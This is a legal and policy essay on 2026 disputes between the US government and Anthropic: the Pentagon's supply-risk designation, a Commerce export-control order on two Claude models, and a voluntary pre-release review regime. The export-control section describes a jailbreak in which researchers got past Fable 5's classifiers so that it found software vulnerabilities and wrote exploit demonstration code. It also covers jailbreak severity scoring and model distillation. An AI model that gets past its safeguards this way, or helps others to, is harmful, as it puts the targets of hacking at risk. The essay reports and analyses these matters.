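The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict." Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box"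 at the argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to behave in certain ways as "manipulating" how it works, and reasoned that the restrictions could deny the Pentagon some of Claude's functions. It did not doubt the company's "noble intentions," but thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why." Katsas also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

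In response to evidence that deployed models don't change, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one during training, so the military can't rely on models "trapped in amber." This is a stronger argument than the remote shutdown Michael first described, but it applies to every AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, the law gives little guidance on which developers the Pentagon may exclude and leaves much to the secretary's judgment.

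Anthropic also objected that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving it notice. The court held that any error was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on June 3. It also held that the need for speed justified giving the company a hearing afterward.

The two courts disagreed most directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Lin had rejected that explanation. Government lawyers had told her that the risk of secret changes to Claude existed regardless of what the contract gave the Pentagon, and she took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have prevented the exclusion. The lawyers' statement makes it harder to treat the refusal as the only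 reason for the exclusion, but it doesn't prove that speech was the reason.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and receiving a designation.

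### A broader law and a familiar conversion

Congress wrote both laws to address sabotage, so using either against an American company over its contract terms put it to a new purpose. Whether that held up in court depended partly on the wording. Judge Lin held the Pentagon to the words "adversary" and "subvert" in the narrower law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her reading, but the words "any person" and "manipulate" in the other law gave it room to let the Pentagon proceed. Officials who want to use an existing law against an AI developer therefore have good reason to prefer the one with the vaguest wording.

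The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them, but the California ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider contractor ban. Other parts of the government had never fully treated Anthropic as a threat. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were already using it, according to news reports. Even in September, the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). By then the Commerce Department had also used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, for different reasons.

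Other suppliers may find it safest to go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If enough of them stop, the designation will achieve part of what Hegseth's unlawful contractor ban was meant to do. AI developers may also hesitate to write safety restrictions into military contracts, including restrictions that a later administration might want.

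Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, having reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Granting rehearing would normally vacate the September judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the court also suspended it.

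## The export-control order against two Anthropic models, June 2026

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 affected all of Anthropic's customers, while the Pentagon's measures mainly threatened its business with the government and government contractors. The order required a license before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting down both models worldwide. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court could rule on it.

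### Three days on the market

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) as more effective than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Government testers in the United States and Britain had tried to get past these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had then approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

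Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little to gain from exaggerating the problem.

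Accounts differ on what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that the company refused (as reported in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

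The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person" (Bloomberg, in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties. A willful violation of the 2018 export-control act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

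In the export regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered an office worker in Paris, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not restrict. Its other models stayed available.

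### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's formal reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else, but he didn't explain how. Sacks was more specific in public. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and called the order a last resort against a company that he said had put its product ahead of safety. Reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns about jailbreaks, according to a trade-press report by Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

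Officials may also have worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that a related report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos came from a single source, and that Anthropic denied anyone had raised the issue with it. If officials were worried about the partners, that fits Lutnick's stated reason better than the jailbreak does. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to get around.

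Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. As the company understood it, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested weaker models and reported that many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

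Anthropic also explained why a successful jailbreak might not be dangerous. As a safety margin, it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. It thought the Amazon technique had only unblocked requests in that margin. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks, would be far more serious, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and said that recalling models over them would therefore "essentially halt all new model deployments."

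More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic in an open letter that Sunday.

Hoefer distinguishes two theories of when to control a model. On an "incremental-risk" view, the government should act only if a model gives an adversary something it couldn't get elsewhere. On a "capability-based" view, a dangerous capability is enough, even if other models have it, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. On the first view, Anthropic's tests are good evidence against the order. The second view could justify the order, but it would also have justified restricting GPT-5.5, which the government did not do.

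The government could have argued instead that Fable 5 was different because of the model behind its safeguards. If a small hole in those safeguards had led to a larger one, the public would have gained access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. That risk was a good reason to want a quick repair, but a weaker reason to cut off every foreign user before Anthropic had seen written evidence.

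### How the order ended

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of more than $900 billion. A lawsuit could have kept its best models off the market for months. Its technical staff talked to officials almost every day and met them at the Commerce Department on June 15.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5. He named them in an annex and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mostly about who used it.

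Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), his letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not set out criteria for doing so or a way to appeal.

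Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- It would give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

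Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic rerouted those to an older model. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The dispute had been hard to settle partly because there was no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much capability it gives a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. The scale doesn't cover who is using a model, so it would not have resolved the concern about partners linked to China.

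### The two provisions Lutnick cited

The June 12 order was an is-informed letter, the kind of notice BIS had used to stop Nvidia's chip sales to China in 2022. BIS usually sends such letters about dealings with particular customers and often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. It had not previously sent one that covered every foreign person.

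Lutnick relied first on a regulation about military intelligence, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS created these controls in January 2021. Normally an exporter needs a license only if it knows that an item is going to, or will be used by, a military-intelligence agency in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. But paragraph (b) of BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an "unacceptable risk" of use by, or diversion to, such an agency.

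The section defines a military-intelligence "end use" narrowly, to mean work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other listed military items for one of these agencies. Finding flaws in a bank's software doesn't clearly qualify. But the government wouldn't have needed to prove such a use, because the section also covers diverting an item to one of these agencies, whatever the agency does with it.

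The order's breadth is harder for the government to defend. Officials could argue that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada under a false name, so only a worldwide restriction would work. But the same argument would apply to almost any online service, and it would give the word "specific" little effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk, but calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, "without precedent."

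The regulation also requires BIS to review license applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That presumption was written for Russian and Chinese military intelligence, but it would have applied to an application to let a Toronto law firm use Fable 5. Lutnick avoided this on June 26 by exempting a list of users from the license requirement.

His second authority was part of the 2018 export-control act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies. The text on FindLaw expressly allows "interim controls", such as telling someone that an export needs a license, so Congress expected letters of this kind.

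But the provision covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." That subsection requires several agencies to identify technologies essential to national security through an ongoing process that must "include a notice and comment period." The government does not appear to have asked for public comment on Fable 5 or models like it before June 12. Commerce could point to its 2018 request for advice on emerging technologies, but BIS was then only asking which technologies it should identify.

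Section 4817 has another limit that got less attention, which bars the Secretary from using this power over technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), the part of IEEPA that protects "informational materials." The Harvard Law Review essay treats that protection as a limit on IEEPA that export-control regulations lack, but Congress included it for controls under section 4817. The government could still argue that the limit doesn't apply, because no court has settled whether a model or its answers are informational materials.

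### Whether an answer releases technology

A license requirement applies only if there is an export. Suppose the Canadian engineer in Seattle asks Fable 5 to find a bug in a program. Her question goes to Anthropic's servers, the model computes a reply, and the reply appears on her screen. She never sees the model's weights, its design or the code that runs it.

Because she is in the United States, nothing has crossed a border, so the government would need the deemed-export rule. Syfert's copy of *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* treats "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when people exchange either orally or in writing.

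BIS took a fairly narrow view of what counts as a release in its 2016 rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The Harvard Law Review essay quotes its explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Nor is "theoretical or potential access" to technology, because it doesn't reveal anything. By this standard, the engineer has used the model without receiving a release of it, because using it did not reveal how to build it.

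The exclusion of object code supports the same conclusion. The deemed-export rule covers "source code (but not object code)." Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, while object code is the version a computer runs. A company can therefore give a foreign employee in Seattle a complete working program in object code without making a deemed export, so it would be odd if sending her only a program's output counted as one. The exclusion helps less in the case of a colleague in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. There, Anthropic would have to rely on the simpler point that the model stayed on its servers.

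BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, as long as the provider didn't transfer the software or the underlying technology. Mayer Brown notes that companies rely on three BIS opinions to this effect, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act that January to give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that House members thought BIS lacked it. This is only modest evidence, since Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify powers an agency already has. BIS's later restrictions on rented chips are stronger evidence, because the bureau again avoided declaring remote access an export and controlled the sale of the chips instead.

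The exemption for published software helps Anthropic less. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "plausible out," because the regulations don't cover software that is already widely available. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but they couldn't get a copy of it because Anthropic kept the weights secret. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to chosen partners. A court would probably distinguish a service open to the public from published software.

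### Three things the government might have been controlling

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possible targets for an export control on a model, and the government's case is quite different for each.

| What the control covers | What a foreign person gets | How well it fits the rules | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A working copy of the model | Best, since the weights are the technology itself | Mostly foreign employees of the developer |
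| Dangerous answers | Information such as how to attack a particular system | Plausible, if the information counts as technology | Users whose requests produce such answers |
| Use of the model | Any answer at all | Worst, given BIS's past treatment of cloud services | Every foreign user |

If the order had covered only the weights, ordinary users would not have noticed. It would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign researchers, possibly including people the company needed to fix the jailbreak. The Biden administration had tried to control some models' weights through the Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration wasn't enforcing that rule.

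Rozenshtein's argument that the model's answers might themselves be controlled is the most inventive one for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a covered item, and covered items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 explained how to build such software, the explanation might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it to the person who asked. When the model writes a program, it also provides source code, which the deemed-export rule explicitly mentions.

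This avoids the problem of whether using a model reveals the model, but it doesn't justify the order Lutnick wrote. He required licenses for the models themselves, and didn't list any kind of answer or identify the controlled items that the models' information would help someone develop or use. Most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. That defense depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. It also conflicts with the 2016 rule, because an answer the model hasn't yet written is at most something a user could potentially get.

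The government could also argue that people can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model picks up some of the first model's abilities, even though its developer has no access to the first model's weights. Anthropic has warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have done this to its models, so it would have had trouble dismissing the risk.

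The Harvard Law Review essay replies that a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of work, yet the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. This is a good argument from the text of the rules, but it is less convincing as policy, because distillation is a practical way to build a competing model and developers already worry about it. However, distillation takes many questions, usually from many accounts, so limiting the volume of use or restricting suspicious accounts would address it without cutting off an engineer who wants help with one bug.

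The order probably exceeded the export rules in restricting ordinary users, but had a stronger legal basis for restricting employees who could handle the model weights. A company challenging the order in court would have faced another obstacle.

### How far courts can review an export control

The 2018 act exempts export controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so without a constitutional claim, a judge would have had little power to decide whether the jailbreak was dangerous or whether 90 minutes was reasonable.

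A company can still claim that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but the standard is demanding. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx complained that export rules made it responsible for the contents of packages it couldn't realistically inspect. The district court in Washington dismissed the case, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 2022. The appeals court said judges can stop an agency on this ground only if it violates a statutory command that is "clear and mandatory," so an ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough.

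This also makes *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that requires judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves, less useful to a challenger. The Supreme Court based that decision on a part of the Administrative Procedure Act that doesn't apply to export controls. A judge might think that answering a prompt isn't a release and still find that Commerce's contrary view wasn't wrong enough to strike down.

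The missing comment period would probably have been a better basis for a claim, since section 4817 explicitly requires one. Commerce could have replied that the military-intelligence regulation was enough by itself. The challenger would then have had to return to the meaning of "export." The 2018 act defines that word to include the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, so Commerce can't extend it without limit by rewriting its own regulations.

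Constitutional claims have no such restriction. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was punishing it for publicly criticizing the government, the motive Judge Lin had provisionally found in the Pentagon case that March. It would have needed evidence that Lutnick shared that motive, and the jailbreak gave him an independent reason to act. It could also have claimed a right to notice and a hearing, though courts let the government act before providing them in an emergency. Finally, it could have raised the First Amendment questions about code from the encryption cases, which were still unsettled.

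### Legion's lawsuit

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The company makes litigation software, had built its platform on Fable 5, and employed developers in Canada. It filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal trial court in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It pointed out that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers fell under the exemption for informational materials, which could have forced the court to decide how far that exemption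 applies to AI.

The company first had to show that the government had caused its injury, because Anthropic itself had cut off the company's access. In its complaint, the company stressed that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Canadian developers made this easier to show. Against an American customer with only American staff, the government could have argued that Lutnick's order never applied to that customer, which had lost access because of how Anthropic chose to comply.

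Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once its developers had access again. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, regretted that the larger question was still open, and argued in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption." Legion could have tried to continue, because Lutnick had kept the right to reinstate the order. But it already had what its business needed, and a court might well have dismissed the case as moot.

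### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They had to ask because Commerce hadn't published its letter, though Bloomberg had published it two days earlier.

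At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. This explains how BIS could act so quickly, but it doesn't resolve the question about section 4817, which requires agencies to work together earlier, when they identify the technology.

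Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon and told the committee that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce office that replaced the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If that is right, the center's findings are hard to reconcile with an order about weak safeguards, though they could still support one about untrustworthy partners. Commerce has not published the evaluation, so outsiders can't check what it found.

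The speed of the order is easier to defend than its secrecy. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks thought, waiting a month for public comments would have been reckless. The unfinished rule on training reports shows how slow the normal process can be. But Commerce could have published the letter, with any sensitive details removed, as soon as Anthropic complied. The company already knew its contents, and foreign customers needed to know why they had lost a service and when they might get it back.

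The order is weakest on equal treatment. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which encouraged suspicions of a vendetta. CEPA, a think tank, objected that officials had reviewed a model before its launch and then disabled it within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. The order also treated Canadian and British users the same as Russian users, and the European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory," according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

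The settlement is some evidence that the order was not a vendetta against Anthropic. Commerce lifted the order in less than three weeks, on terms Anthropic publicly welcomed, while the Pentagon was still in litigation with the company in two courts. But the terms applied only to Anthropic, and at the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary review process that Trump had ordered on June 2.

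## Voluntary review before release, June to December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's two models. The order created a voluntary process for developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. By the end of June, OpenAI was holding back a new model at the government's request, although officials hadn't finished designing the process.

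### A secret test and a 30-day look

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the process. They had to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold.

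The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners."
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

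Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end with release to the partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long they can have the model to themselves. In theory, a developer and the government could agree never to release it to anyone else. News reports, however, often described the 30 days as a wait before public release.

The length of the review had been in dispute. A May draft that Trump rejected allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

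The test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, while Biden's 2023 order covered both dangers. The Congressional Research Service sees this narrower focus as part of a shift from AI safety toward security. It also notes that the new order provides no additional money and leaves unclear who will do much of the technical work.

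### No statute for developers

Trump cited only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States," which is standard wording at the start of an executive order. Biden had named the Defense Production Act when he required reports on AI training. Trump didn't need such a law to have officials design a program and invite companies to join, but *Youngstown* would have been an obstacle to forcing them.

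Section 3(c) of the order bars anyone from reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have stopped him quickly.

Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, including export controls. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue to enforce the 30-day limit if its review ran longer.

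### The GPT-5.6 release

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26. That day it instead offered the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company was working with officials toward a general release. Adam Conner quotes both statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

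Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the partners. OpenAI wrote that their participation "has been shared with the government." *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the intelligence firm Stratfor, describes them as vetted by the government. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that officials approved access one partner at a time.

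On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The launch followed the next day, after the public had waited 13 days.

OpenAI gave the model to partners first and then waited for permission to release it more widely. The executive order instead lets the government see a model before partners get it, and has no step for approving public release. The framework wasn't due for another five weeks, so officials were working without finished rules.

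OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but two weeks earlier Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market. That probably influenced OpenAI's decision, though it had other reasons to cooperate. According to a Just Security essay, an OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. The essay also argues that leading developers benefit from partnering with the White House because it makes them look responsible and helps keep out smaller rivals. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

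Google also cooperated before the framework existed. On July 21 it said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order made the test and its threshold secret but did not classify the framework, so observers expected to read it. The official told Axios that the framework being unclassified didn't mean officials would "broadcast" it "to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

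The next day, officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Nothing in it restricts open models after their release.
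- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) interprets the limits on employees as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, volunteering a model could disrupt a developer's work, since developers use their unreleased models internally.

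The reported definition also shifts as the leading models improve. Unless officials interpret it differently, a model just behind the leaders would not qualify for review, even if it could hack as well as the models that alarmed the government in June.

The voluntary review excludes open models, which leaves out many of the Chinese systems that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who follows AI policy, told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for those systems. His point is fair, since the government can restrict Chinese models by other means. But the exclusion also covers American open models, and some of their developers would rather be included because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Officials told companies that they might add open models later, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

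Even the companies that attended may not have seen a final version. More than a week later, officials were still working on testing standards and deciding what roles two civilian agencies would play, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

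More than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know who had access to it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

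Others have sought the document through public-records law. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, requested a copy and argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records." The advocacy group Protect Democracy (2026) sent requests on August 7 and had sued by September 1. The official's remark to Axios could help them, because the government can't use the exemption for classified records to withhold a document it hasn't classified. It may still try to withhold parts as confidential business information or internal deliberations.

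Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies have used the finished framework. The government doesn't publish a list of covered models or the results of reviews, and the GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber cases both came before August.

In late September, the White House added another voluntary arrangement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Officials met the six companies again on December 3. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from Russian state media, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also promised to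 hire outside auditors by the end of December. Duball's title calls these promises "morally binding," which suggests that they aren't legally binding.

### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

De facto licensing means that companies wait for government approval before releasing a model, even though no law requires them to. Conner argues that the administration has created such a system, since it now sets the standards for models, influences who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. The export-control order against Anthropic shows other developers what may happen if they refuse a request.

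Conner is most worried about favoritism. The government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or delay one company's model while approving one from a company the president's family had invested in. Conner presents these cases as hypothetical, but under a secret process outsiders would have trouble finding out if something similar had happened.

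Conner also calls the June letter to Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to create a license. This overstates the legal conflict, since the order did not change export controls, but it reasonably describes the signal that companies received.

Critics on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted the day of OpenAI's limited release, called the program "involuntary" and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had attacked Biden's reports in 2024, now expected "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" from Trump. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Gao that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance," in which a company can't really refuse once officials see a security risk.

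Defenders of the framework mainly answer that the developers consented to it. The largest developers helped shape it, and they have the money and lawyers to resist if they want to. Some had also cooperated before anyone threatened them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for government testing since 2024. That makes it harder to attribute all cooperation to the June letter, though the early testing did not involve waiting for approval to release a model.

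A voluntary scheme can also move quickly. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in less than two weeks, while BIS never finished its rule on training reports. If a new model can find flaws in hospital or bank software, a few weeks' warning could let people fix some of them before attackers get the same tool.

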